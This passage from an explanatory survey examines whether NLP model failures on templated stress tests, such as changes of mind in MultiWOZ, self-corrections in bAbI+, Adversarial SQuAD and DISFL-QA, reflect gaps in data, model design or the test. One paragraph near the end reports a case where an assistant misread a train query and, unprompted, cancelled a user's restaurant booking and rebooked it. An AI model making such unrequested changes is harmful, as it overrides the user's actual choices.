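| Edited hypotheses | 51.5% → 57.9% | 74.9% → 67.4% |
| Edited tables | 44.0% → 50.4% | 74.9% → 69.7% |

Training on three times as many altered examples raised the score by less than two points on the altered tables and not at all on the altered hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues had expected a sound model to learn to handle both kinds of input, and concluded that the one they tested needed a better design or better training.

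In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) returned to Adversarial SQuAD with a different way of choosing the inoculation examples. They trained a model on the challenge set for five rounds and scored its answer to each question after each round. They then selected the questions whose scores varied most, rather than a random sample, on the theory that a model learns most from cases that are ambiguous to it. The scores below are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

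| | Original SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 random examples | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
| 500 ambiguous examples | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The shuffled version prevents a model from succeeding just by ignoring the last sentence, and TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions. With 500 ambiguous examples, the gap between the original and adversarial scores nearly vanished, partly because the original score fell. Measured against the original score before that drop, 86.3, the model recovered about 80% of its loss.

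Chen and Tanrikulu say their method damages performance on other tasks less than random selection does, but their own scores show slightly more damage on SQuAD and TriviaQA. They also don't say whether they excluded the 500 training examples from the 1,787 examples they used to measure the improvement. If they didn't, the model had already seen more than a quarter of the test.

### What the dialogue benchmarks leave out

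Retraining gives indirect evidence about a dataset. For MultiWOZ there is also direct evidence, starting with how Budzianowski and colleagues collected it.

A program wrote each user's task by sampling slots and values at random, and the worker playing the user received the instructions a little at a time. One sample task is to find a moderately priced restaurant that serves Australasian food, and to try British food if there isn't one. A second worker, playing the clerk, typed each request into a web form that searched a database. The form kept its contents from turn to turn, and they became the official record of the conversation.

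The users were therefore following a script and had no wishes of their own to reconsider. *Taskmaster-1* (2019), by contrast, collected 13,215 conversations without giving workers detailed scripts, and reports that the conversations were more realistic and varied as a result.

The scripted changes weaken the strongest version of the argument. A tracker that always recorded the first value would get the switch from Australasian to British food wrong, so MultiWOZ gives a learner some reason to prefer the latest value. But it has no users who change a settled choice without prompting.

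Jakobovits, Piccinno and Altun (2022), in *What Did You Say?*, measured how far back in a conversation a tracker must look at each turn to update the record correctly. In the MultiWOZ test set, 85.8% of turns either needed no update or needed only the user's latest message. Including the clerk's last message raised the figure to 96.5%, and the remaining 3.5% of turns depended on something earlier.

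They checked this with T5, a general-purpose language model trained as a tracker. At each turn they added T5's update to the correct previous record, so that old mistakes didn't count again. Given only the user's latest message, T5 got 77.2% of the records right, compared with 85.7% when it also had the clerk's last message and 89.9% with the entire conversation. So a tracker can do well on MultiWOZ with hardly any memory. These are single runs, but the pattern matches the count.

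This finding shows that the benchmark is narrow, but not quite that it lacks changes of mind. A templated change such as "change taxi leave at to 15:00" also contains everything the tracker needs in the latest message, so it wouldn't count as needing memory by this measure. Jakobovits and colleagues also observe, more relevantly, that MultiWOZ users sometimes change a value but rarely withdraw one or say that they no longer mind. Such withdrawals occur in 2.08% of turns, and in only 0.27% of turns in SGD, another large benchmark. The researchers conclude that trackers cannot learn from these datasets when to remove a value.

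The values are also lopsided. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge is the destination in half of the train conversations, although there are 13 possible destinations. One tracker filled in Cambridge for a user who had mentioned only a day of travel. The ordinary test set has the same bias, so it may not reveal this kind of error. When Qian and colleagues replaced the names and other values in the test set with ones the trackers had never seen, a tracker built on the language model BART fell from 56.0% to 27.0% accuracy.

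Real conversations are lopsided too, and Qian and colleagues wrote that this kind of bias isn't strictly an error and that better models should deal with it. But they did blame the dataset for inconsistent records. Some workers wrote down a hotel or museum that the clerk had suggested, while others in the same situation didn't. They corrected this in over 70% of conversations, and TRADE's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 55.2%. Some of that gain came from the corrected test set, which accepted answers previously marked wrong.

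### Unfamiliar requests and recovery from them

Li and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence with CoCo, the generator of unfamiliar requests. They trained a language model to write a user's message from the clerk's last line and a list of details the user should mention. A program then alters the list by dropping, changing or adding details, and the model writes a message to match. One filter rejects messages that leave out a required value, and another rejects those that mention anything not on the list.

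The trackers' accuracy fell by up to 11.8 points when the test used values absent from the training set, and by about 10 more when the values came from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotel names from Wikipedia. Unusual combinations of details lowered the scores further. TripPy, the most robust of the three trackers, fell from 61.3% on the original test to 35.5% on the hardest version.

Odd wording is unlikely to explain this. Three people judged samples of the messages, and by majority vote they rated 82% of those with rare combinations human-like, compared with 87% of the real ones. They also judged that 96% of the generated messages matched their labels, compared with 85% of the real messages.

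Li and colleagues then added generated conversations to the training data, using new values that differed from those in the test. TripPy's accuracy on the hardest version rose to 56.2%, recovering about 80% of what it had lost, and its accuracy on the original test rose to 62.6%. This resembles Outcome 1, although they added much more data than inoculation uses.

The new data helped only with the kind of case it contained. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training on CoCo conversations did not improve TRADE's performance when users changed their minds. If the training data is at fault, this is expected, since a tracker would need examples for each gap. A critic would reply that needing separate examples for every situation is itself a fault in the model.

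### A benchmark in which users did change their goals

Users' goals often changed in older dialogue benchmarks. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2016) describes a 2014 competition for trackers in which paid callers phoned an automated system to find restaurants. The organisers deliberately allowed the callers' goals to change, unlike in the first challenge.

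| Share of calls with a change in | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of food | 37.3% | 34.0% | 40.9% |
| Area | 2.9% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Price range | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Any of these | 40.1% | 37.0% | 44.5% |

Calls averaged just under eight turns, so at least one turn in twenty involved a change. A tracker trained on these calls would have had hundreds of examples of a user replacing one type of food with another.

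The instructions still caused most of the changes. Callers sometimes had to find more than one restaurant, and if no restaurant matched they had to ask for something else, such as Indian food instead of Italian. The database had very few restaurants for many of the 91 types of food. Budzianowski and colleagues later used much the same method. Because the callers were following instructions, the 2014 calls don't show how often people change their minds spontaneously, but they do show that dataset designers can make goal changes frequent. Henderson and colleagues also included a simple tracker with a rule for changing goals, so a developer could address the problem in the model as well.

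### Mixed outcomes and skewed labels

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a result can fall between their three outcomes and then needs deeper analysis. For example, on Adversarial SQuAD, BiDAF recovered only part of its loss. Its partial recovery suggests a gap in the data, the remaining loss could come from a weakness of the model, and BiDAF's drop on the original test suggests a conflict between the two datasets. TRADE's result on changed minds is similarly mixed, since the model recovered part of its loss but got slightly worse on the original conversations.

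Liu and colleagues also concede that the method needs a reasonable balance of labels in the challenge examples. Naik and colleagues' sixth stress test, on antonyms, contains only contradictions. A model could master it by always answering "contradiction", and would then do badly on the original test. That would count as Outcome 3, but it wouldn't show whether the model understands antonyms, so Liu and colleagues left this test out of their main analysis.

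The same problem may have affected Gupta and colleagues. None of their altered examples had the answer "neutral", although a third of the ordinary test pairs are neutral. After inoculation with 100 edited hypotheses, accuracy on ordinary entailment and contradiction pairs fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, while accuracy on the full test fell by more than seven points. If the pairs they sampled are typical, accuracy on neutral pairs must have dropped by about 20 points, probably because the model had learned to stop giving that answer. Skewed labels can't explain the damage from the edited tables, because those also lowered accuracy on ordinary entailment and contradiction pairs, from 72.0% to 66.1%.

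## The case that the model is at fault

Retraining can remove a failure without removing its cause. Suppose a tracker needs several thousand examples to learn to change a departure time when a customer asks. It may need several thousand more to handle a cancellation, and another batch to handle a change from one taxi to two. Each batch raises a score, and each time the developer can blame a gap in the old dataset. But a person who has never worked at a booking desk can handle all three requests on their first day. In that case, adding data hides the shared cause of the failures, which is that the model learns too little from each example.

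Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, argues that public rankings favour models that work well only with enormous amounts of text. A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood, while the language model T5 learned from about 130 billion, and the rankings don't account for that difference. Linzen wants every ranked model to train on the same moderate amount of text and to face tests that nobody may train on. Under those rules, showing that targeted retraining fixes a failure could not excuse the model.

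### Self-corrections in restaurant bookings

Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) used a templated test to make a similar case in *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*. They started from bAbI, a collection of restaurant-booking dialogues that Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) generated with a program for *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*. In its simplest task, a booking needs four details: cuisine, location, price range and party size. The system asks for any that the user has left out, then issues a database query containing all four. The training and test sets have 1,000 dialogues each and share no requests.

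The users in bAbI speak in clean sentences. Shalyminov and colleagues inserted three kinds of disfluency from templates and called the result bAbI+.

| Disfluency | Example | Share of user turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | "we will be uhm eight" | 40% |
| Restart | "good morning uhm yeah good morning" | 5% |
| Self-correction | "with french food uhm sorry with spanish food" | 21% |

A turn can contain more than one of these, and the rate of self-corrections is lower than in real speech. Each correction happens within a single message, whereas in Kim and colleagues' work, users reverse a decision from earlier in the conversation. The score is the share of final queries with all four values correct.

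The model was a memory network, a design from *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) that Bordes and colleagues had already used on bAbI. It chooses each reply as follows:

1. It turns every earlier message, from the user or the system, into one vector (a list of numbers) by combining the vectors of its words. Extra markers record who wrote the message and when. Call the vector for message $i$ $m_i$.
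2. It turns the user's latest message into a vector $u$ in the same way.
3. It compares $u$ with each stored message and converts the matches into weights that add up to 1: $p_i = \text{softmax}(u^\top m_i)$.
4. It adds up the stored messages in proportion to those weights: $o = \sum_i p_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the vector it reads out for message $i$.
5. It compares $o + u$ with every reply on a fixed list, which includes the possible queries, and picks the best match.

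If three stored messages have match scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the reply depends mostly on the first.

Self-corrections are hard for this design because it encodes all of "with french food uhm sorry with spanish food" as one vector. If the network only added up the word vectors, a user who switched from Spanish to French would produce the same vector. Shalyminov and colleagues used a version that also encodes word order, and they expected it to learn corrections from suitable training data. But the network applies its attention weights to whole messages, so it can't give "spanish" more weight than "french".

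| Trained on | Queries right in training | Tested on | Queries right in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 100% | bAbI | 100% |
| bAbI | 100% | bAbI+ | 28% |
| bAbI+ | 67% | bAbI | 99% |
| bAbI+ | 72% | bAbI+ | 53% |

The 28% is weak evidence against the network, because it couldn't learn what "sorry" does from clean dialogues. The 72% is stronger evidence. Even after training on bAbI+, the network got more than a quarter of its own training queries wrong, which missing examples can't explain.

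Shalyminov and colleagues then made larger training sets by repeatedly running the templates over the original dialogues. For each size, they tried several network settings and reported the best.

| Training dialogues | Queries right in training | Queries right in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| 5,000 | 72.7% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| 50,000 | 82.6% | 78.2% |
| 100,000 | 83.3% | 80.5% |

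Going from 10,000 to 100,000 dialogues added about 15 points. At that rate the network would need a million dialogues to reach 95%, and progress was slowing, with the last doubling adding only 2.3 points. Shalyminov and colleagues conclude that the network can learn self-corrections in principle but needs an impractical amount of data. Even the claim that it can learn them in principle may be too strong, because with 100,000 dialogues it still missed one in six of its training queries.

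### A parser with the knowledge built in

For comparison, Shalyminov and colleagues ran DyLan, a parser based on a linguistic theory called Dynamic Syntax. DyLan builds up the meaning of a dialogue word by word and records its steps. When a speaker self-corrects, it goes back to an earlier step and continues with the new words, so that Spanish replaces French. It got every value right on both bAbI and bAbI+ without training on either.

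A reviewer objected that this was trivial, because DyLan is a carefully tuned system of rules. Shalyminov and colleagues replied that nobody had written rules for this dataset's self-corrections, and that the general grammar already covers them. That is a fair answer to the charge of tuning, although one of the researchers had extended the grammar by hand to cover bAbI's words and constructions. The comparison still doesn't test learning, because DyLan could handle self-corrections before the experiment, while the memory network had to learn from examples what "sorry" means.

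Perfect scores are also easy to get on program-generated dialogues. Bordes and colleagues point out that hand-written rules can score 100% on all five of their simulated tasks. On real telephone calls from the 2014 tracking competition, their 28 rules selected the right reply 33.3% of the time, and the memory network did so 41.1% of the time.

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited experience can produce high skill in a system that generalises poorly. This is a reason to discount both scores in this comparison, because DyLan owed its score to built-in knowledge and the memory network needed 100,000 dialogues to reach its best score.

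The comparison with people has the same flaw. An adult who understands "french, sorry, spanish" has been hearing corrections since infancy, while the memory network had no language training before its 1,000 dialogues. The original bAbI task also uses only 86 different words. Linzen accepts that comparisons with people can be unfair, but in Linzen's example the models have the advantage, because they are trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source as the test.

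*Bootstrapping incremental dialogue systems from minimal data* (Eshghi, Shalyminov and Lemon, 2017) comes closer to testing learning. It combines the same grammar with a system that learns by trial and error how to conduct a dialogue. After training on five dialogues, the combined system could process 74% of bAbI and 65% of bAbI+. This is remarkable for so little training data, but the ability to follow a correction still came from the grammar.

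### A different network, the same thousand dialogues

Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández (2018), in *Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation*, repeated the experiment with an encoder-decoder, another kind of neural network, which reads the dialogue word by word and then writes its reply word by word. While writing, it uses attention to look back at individual words rather than whole messages. Trained on the same 1,000 bAbI+ dialogues, it got 98.7% of the test queries right, even though it had to write out each query, which is harder than picking one from a list. Without attention, the same kind of network got 0.2% right.

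A thousand dialogues were enough for a network with a suitable design and no built-in grammar, which is further evidence that the fault lies with the memory network rather than with neural networks in general.

The training data still mattered. When Hupkes and colleagues trained their network on clean dialogues, it got only 50.4% of the bAbI+ queries right. It handled hesitations and restarts almost perfectly, so self-corrections caused nearly all the errors. The network seemed to choose at random between the old value and the new one. In one dialogue it booked for six people after the user had said "six oh no eight", but correctly changed a moderate price range to a cheap one.

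The memory network could also learn to handle some changes of mind. In another bAbI task, users change between one and four details after the first query. Bordes and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 of these dialogues, and it then chose every reply correctly. In that task, each new value arrives in a separate message, with its own vector and its own place in the order. The result supports the idea that bAbI+ was hard because it put two competing values into one vector. But when the dialogues used cuisines and locations absent from the training dialogues, the basic network chose 78.9% of replies correctly and made at least one error in every dialogue.

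### Two similar experiments, opposite verdicts

Kim and colleagues and Shalyminov and colleagues ran much the same experiment. Both groups injected templated corrections, watched the scores fall, retrained the models and saw a partial recovery. Kim and colleagues blamed the benchmark, and Shalyminov and colleagues blamed the model. The figures for the change-of-mind test are for Transformer-DST in the single scenario:

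| | Change-of-mind test | bAbI+, 1,000 dialogues | bAbI+, 100,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without corrections | 54.47% | 100% | 100% |
| Score with corrections, before retraining | 49.84% | 28% | 28% |
| Score with corrections, after retraining | 52.32% | 53% | 80.5% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 54% | 35% | 73% |

The amount of recovery can't explain the verdicts, because the model with the largest recovery in the table is one of those judged to be at fault. The two groups applied different standards without stating them. Let $n(\alpha)$ be the number of training examples a model needs to reach accuracy $\alpha$ on a given kind of case. Kim and colleagues required only that the trackers improve once they had suitable examples, which amounts to asking whether $n(\alpha)$ is finite. Shalyminov and colleagues asked whether a developer could realistically collect $n(\alpha)$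 dialogues.

The verdicts change when each standard is applied to the other study's models. The memory network went from 28% to 80.5% with no change in its basic design, so by Kim and colleagues' reasoning bAbI was at fault for leaving out disfluencies. Kim and colleagues' own trackers are harder to judge by the practical standard. Transformer-DST got most of its improvement from about 2,500 injected conversations, which were easy to generate from templates, but collecting 2,500 real conversations in which people change their minds would be a large project, given that all of MultiWOZ has 10,438.

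Both standards have problems. Under the "in principle" standard, almost no model is at fault, since a large enough network can learn most patterns from enough examples. The "practical" standard depends on the budget, so the same network could be at fault in a small company but not in a large one. Inoculation has a stricter limit of 1,000 examples, and under it a model is weak if its score doesn't change at all, which didn't happen in either experiment.

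A comparison between two models on the same data is easier to defend, because it doesn't require deciding how much data is reasonable. Hupkes and colleagues' network reached 98.7% with 1,000 dialogues, and the memory network couldn't match that with 100,000, which shows that the memory network learns this task badly.

### When the training data is enough

Geiger and colleagues' condition for a fair test also relies on a comparison between learners. The training data must show every small operation with every possible input. This condition comes from a deliberately simple baseline learner, which is given the breakdown of the problem into operations. The baseline stores the output of each operation for each input it sees during training, and looks the answers up during testing. A training set is fair if this baseline solves the task perfectly. A neural network that fails on the same data has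 failed to use information the data contained.

Hupkes and colleagues' network can serve much the same purpose for bAbI+, because its near-perfect score shows that the 1,000 dialogues contained enough information to learn the task. A rough count supports this. With ten cuisines, ten locations, three price ranges and four party sizes, there are at most 198 ways to replace one value with another. The training set has about 5,000 user turns, and 21% of them contain corrections, so a typical replacement would occur about five times.

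Geiger and colleagues tested their own condition on natural language inference. They generated pairs of sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" and "no tall kid does not kick some large rock" (the first implies the second). Any two different nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs counted as unrelated, so all the difficulty came from how "every", "some", "no", "not every" and negation combine. The sentence patterns allow more than $10^{26}$ distinct pairs, and they labeled the pairs with a theorem prover.

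In the hardest version, the 500,000 training examples carried only the minimum information that the baseline needs. Since the baseline learns from the answer to every intermediate step, Geiger and colleagues gave the neural networks those answers too. They trained each network five times, and averaged the results:

| Network | How it handles the two sentences | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | separately | 54.0% |
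| Tree-structured network | separately | 53.7% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | separately | 52.5% |
| Recurrent network with attention | links their words, but not step by step | 47.3% |
| Joint tree network | together, phrase by phrase | 80.2% |
| Joint tree network with a richer combining step | together, phrase by phrase | 90.3% |

Guessing would score about 33%. The recurrent network without attention got 98.4% of its training examples right, so it had fitted the data without learning the general rule. Doubling the vector size made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues concluded that "The Problem is Architecture". Three of the standard networks compress each sentence into its own vector before comparing the two, which is too late to work out how the parts of one sentence relate to the parts of the other. The two joint networks have the right step-by-step structure built in.

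That conclusion didn't hold for long in its broad form. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a general-purpose model with no such tree built in, and it got 88.5% on the hardest version of the task. A recurrent network they trained from scratch got 46.3%.

BERT differs from the recurrent network in design, but it was also pretrained on about 3.3 billion words. The experiment doesn't show which of the two made the difference. If it was the pretraining, then the earlier networks did lack data, though not the kind that the fairness condition covers.

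### One dataset, several rules

A fair dataset guarantees success only for a learner that already knows the right structure. Other learners may find several rules that fit the same examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. If $R(f)$ is the error of model $f$ on ordinary data and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models the procedure could produce, those near-equals are

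$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R(g) + \varepsilon\}$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. Ordinary testing can't choose between the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, so the choice falls to details such as the random numbers that start the training.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the data rewards the wrong rule. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious moles in a set of medical photographs, and a model that used the marks scored better than one that ignored them. A structural failure should appear in every model trained on that data, whereas underspecification should cause only some of the models to fail.

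In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found an extreme case of such variation. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference dataset, MultiNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so a conclusion about BERT based on one model would depend heavily on which model was tested.

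D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing on Naik and colleagues' stress tests when they also varied the random starting point of BERT's pretraining. Across runs, accuracy varied much more on most of the stress tests than on the ordinary test, and ordinary test accuracy predicted stress test accuracy poorly. They concluded that a stress test result applies to one trained model, and that claims about a model design need results from several training runs.

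By that standard, Kim and colleagues' single scores are weak evidence about any one tracker, because the ordinary variation between its runs may not show how much its handling of users who change their minds varies. The bAbI+ results may reflect the same problem. The memory network had the same training data in two rows of the table, but it got 67% of its training queries right in one row and 72% in the other.

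Which rule a model learns also depends on what it learned earlier. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, trained versions of RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted two rules at once. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", and no negative example had either. The test separated the two features to show which rule each model had learned.

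Models pretrained on between one million and one billion words often detected the grammatical feature but tended to rely on the superficial one. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, relied on the grammatical feature fairly regularly. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on more text needed fewer of these examples to switch to that rule. The number of examples a model needs therefore depends partly on its pretraining data, although the case against the model attributes that number to a defect in how the model learns.

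Linzen, despite wanting models that learn faster, says that what a model learns always comes from its own preferences and the patterns in its data together. The bAbI+ experiments allow a rough measurement of this. These are the shares of bAbI+ test queries that each network got right:

| | Trained on clean dialogues | Trained on bAbI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Memory network | 28% | 53% |
| Encoder-decoder with attention | 50.4% | 98.7% |

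Better data alone added 25 points to the memory network's score, and a better network alone added about 22. If the gains simply added together, making both changes would give about 75%. The actual result was 98.7%, so about 23 points came from combining the two changes. The exact split is uncertain because the two networks produced their answers in different ways. Shalyminov and colleagues changed only the data, got 53% and blamed the network. They could have blamed the data instead if they had changed only the network, since the score would still have been only about 50%.

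## The case that the test is at fault

Both verdicts so far assume that a templated test measures the skill it targets, but sometimes it doesn't. Because a program writes every case from a few patterns, the cases can contain clues that let a model pass without the skill. The patterns can also be odd in ways unrelated to the skill, causing a model that has it to fail.

### Passing without the skill

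Naik and colleagues built their numerical stress test to check whether inference models can calculate. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about the phrases "more than" and "less than" get 82% of it right without looking at a single number. Guessing would get a third. The rules apply in this order:

| Rule | Pairs it covers | Pairs it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence contains one of the phrases, answer "contradiction" | 1,235 | 1,235 |
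| If the hypothesis contains one, answer "neutral" | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| Otherwise, answer "entailment" | 3,697 | 2,466 |
| All three together | 7,596 | 6,233 |

In one pair, the premise is that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the hypothesis is that Tim has less than 750 pounds. The rules label the pair "neutral", although 350 is less than 750.

Rules this simple would explain how ESIM mastered the test after 100 examples. A low score is still evidence that a model can't calculate, since one that could would get nearly every pair right, but a high score after retraining is very weak evidence that it can. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that if a model quickly masters a challenge set and gets worse at its original task, the set probably covers one narrow aspect of a skill.

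Adversarial SQuAD, the reading test with a distracting sentence at the end of each passage, has a different shortcut. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) trained BiDAF on passages with such sentences. They then built a variant of the test that puts the distracting sentence first and uses different fake answers, such as Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean.

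| Test | BiDAF's F1 score, ordinary training | With distracting sentences in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distracting sentence last, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distracting sentence first, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered 87% of the loss on the usual test and 12% of the loss on the variant. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers it had seen before. They changed both the sentence's position and the fake answers in the variant, so we can't tell from the scores which shortcut mattered more.

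The same test can also exaggerate a failure. Its main version tries up to five distracting sentences on each question and keeps the one that lowers the score most. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on this version, but only to 89.2 with one distracting sentence picked at random. With five versions of every question, a person is likely to slip on at least one for unrelated reasons. Only 27.3% of people's new mistakes came from the distracting sentence, compared with 96.6% of the models' mistakes. Because Jia and Liang tested people too, they could tell ordinary slips from the weakness they were looking for. BiDAF also did better with a random sentence, scoring 45.7 instead of 34.3, but that is still 30 points below its original score.

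### What the injected turns leave open

The change-of-mind turns also have weaknesses. In the taxi conversation, the request to leave at 15:00 comes after the user has written "No, that's it. Thank you!" and the clerk has replied "Completed."

Kim and colleagues put the change at the end so that the tracker would have to handle the longest possible history. They also made each request as explicit as possible, which undermines that aim because a tracker that reads the last message needs the history only to keep the other slots unchanged. A short program could pass the test by copying the previous record, searching the message for "change" and "to", and writing the new value into the named slot. It would fail on "actually, make it three o'clock", where the listener has to work out which booking the user means. Success on the injected turns would therefore show little about how well a tracker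 follows a long conversation.

Placing the added turn after the goodbye causes a separate problem. MultiWOZ conversations normally stop at the goodbye, so a tracker trained on them has seen few requests that come later. In the taxi example, the clerk has already booked a black Volkswagen and given out its phone number by then. A tracker that misses the new leaving time might miss any late request, including one for something the user had never mentioned. Putting the change in the middle would avoid this, but the program would have to correct every later record, and later messages might still refer to the old value.

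The slot names may affect the results too. "Taxi leave at" is a database label, and a tracker may not connect it with the times that users mention in ordinary English. The label could also make the test easier, since it identifies the slot exactly.

The values may be unusual too, since the program picks them without regard to how often users ask for them, and trackers do worse with unfamiliar values even in unaltered conversations. Some injected requests could also make the record inconsistent. For example, if a user has chosen a particular hotel in the south and the template changes the hotel area to north, the official answer keeps the hotel's name but lists its area as north. A tracker that sensibly dropped the name would be marked wrong.

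Kim and colleagues did not include a control, such as a templated turn that changes nothing. Even a harmless extra turn could account for nearly half of Transformer-DST's drop, by the estimate given earlier. A few different controls, each added after the goodbye in the taxi conversation, would help to separate the possible causes:

| Extra turn | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| "Thanks again, goodbye." | how many records were already wrong |
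| "Wait, it might be better to keep taxi leave at 11:45." | whether the tracker overwrites a value whenever it meets this kind of sentence |
| "Wait, it might be better to set taxi arrive by to 16:00." | whether it can handle any late request in database wording |
| "Actually, make the taxi three o'clock." | whether ordinary wording makes the change easier or harder |

Controls that change nothing matter most after retraining, when a tracker may have become too ready to update. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a harmful case of an unwarranted update, the opposite of an old-value error. A simulated MultiWOZ user booked the Lucky Star restaurant for six people at noon on Sunday, then asked about a train leaving on Monday after 16:45. The assistant, running on the small model GPT-5.4-nano, took this as a change to the restaurant booking.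 It cancelled the Sunday table and booked one for Monday at 17:00. A test that injects only changes would not catch this error.

Kim and colleagues' answer to the charge of artificiality is that a failure on such explicit requests is telling in itself.

The message does contain everything a person would need to act on it, as that argument says, but a complete message can still be unlike anything in a tracker's training data. Some of the evidence favours Kim and colleagues. In their taxi examples, the tracker accepted a new leaving time of 10:15 and a new destination, both after the goodbye and both in database wording, so neither the late position nor the wording makes the tracker fail every time. Retraining can't settle the question, because the new training conversations had both of these features as well as the change of mind, and a tracker that improved may have learned to cope with any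 of the three.

### Corrections written by people and by a program

Question answering offers a direct comparison between generated corrections and human ones. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DISFL-QA*, started from the second version of SQuAD, in which some questions have no answer in the passage and the model should recognise this. (This is Aditya Gupta of Google, not the Gupta whose group tested inference from tables.)

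Trained linguists rewrote 11,825 of the questions so that the person asking starts to say one thing and then corrects it. They spent about two and a half minutes on each question, used the passage to find a tempting false start, and left out fillers like "um". One result was "In what country is Norse found no wait Normandy". The model T5 correctly answered France to the original question but answered Denmark to the rewritten one. Other raters judged that 96% of the rewritten questions kept the original meaning and that 88.5% sounded natural, and annotators then revised the rest.

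A program wrote a second set. It took a name or another word from the passage, or the opening of a different question, and inserted it before the right words along with a phrase of correction. One of its questions was "Who was a prominent Saint Nicholas no I mean Huguenot in Holland?" Gupta and colleagues then tested models that had trained only on fluent questions. These are their F1 scores:

| Model | Fluent questions | Program's corrections | Human corrections |
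|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 89.59 | 65.27 | 61.64 |
| T5, answerable questions only | 93.71 | 81.73 | 80.39 |
| BERT | 77.46 | 62.53 | 57.81 |
| BERT, answerable questions only | 89.63 | 80.52 | 78.88 |

The human corrections were harder than the generated ones in every row, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. The generated corrections therefore slightly understated the difficulty. For the full T5 model, they caused 87% of the drop that the human ones did.

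A large part of that drop came from T5 wrongly treating answerable questions as unanswerable, which had little to do with mixing up the two halves of a correction. T5 made this mistake 71 times on fluent questions and 1,091 times on questions with human corrections, while its count of plain wrong answers rose only from 150 to 168. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the corrections made ordinary questions look like the trick questions in the training data. A version of T5 trained and tested only on answerable questions did not have the option of calling a question unanswerable, and its score dropped 13 points instead of 28.

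They also tried training T5 on each kind of correction and testing it on the human ones:

| Extra training | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.31 | 90.06 | 61.64 |
| Program's corrections | 78.86 | 85.96 | 82.27 |
| A quarter of the human corrections | 83.58 | 83.84 | 83.71 |
| All the human corrections | 86.40 | 86.53 | 86.46 |

Training on generated corrections recovered 74% of the loss, and training on about 1,800 human ones recovered 89%. Much of the benefit of templates therefore carried over to questions that no template had produced. This is useful to developers, who can generate such data cheaply.

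The transfer may be less impressive than it looks. After training on the program's corrections, T5 scored 78.86 on answerable questions. A version of T5 that never had to decide whether a question was answerable scored 80.39 on the same questions without any training on corrections. The generated data may mostly have taught the model to stop rejecting odd-looking questions. After training on the human data, the model scored 86.40, which suggests that it learned something more about corrections. Comparisons between the two versions of T5 are rough because their original training sets differed.

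Gupta and colleagues' human corrections are not recordings of real speech, either. The linguists had time to think and were told to make the questions challenging, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that spoken questions would have been better. More than half of the disfluencies in Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls, are simple repetitions, while over 90% of those in Gupta and colleagues' dataset are corrections or restarts. A program trained to clean up Switchboard transcripts recovered only about four of T5's 28 lost points. Data from real speech was less useful for this test than artificial corrections designed to resemble it.

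### How often people correct themselves

A test can also misrepresent how common a problem is. Shalyminov and colleagues cite research by Hough that found self-corrections in 20% of turns in the British National Corpus, a large collection of everyday English. The research also found them in 40% of turns in the Map Task, a set of recorded conversations in which two people work towards a goal. On this evidence, the correction rate in bAbI+, 21% of user turns, is modest.

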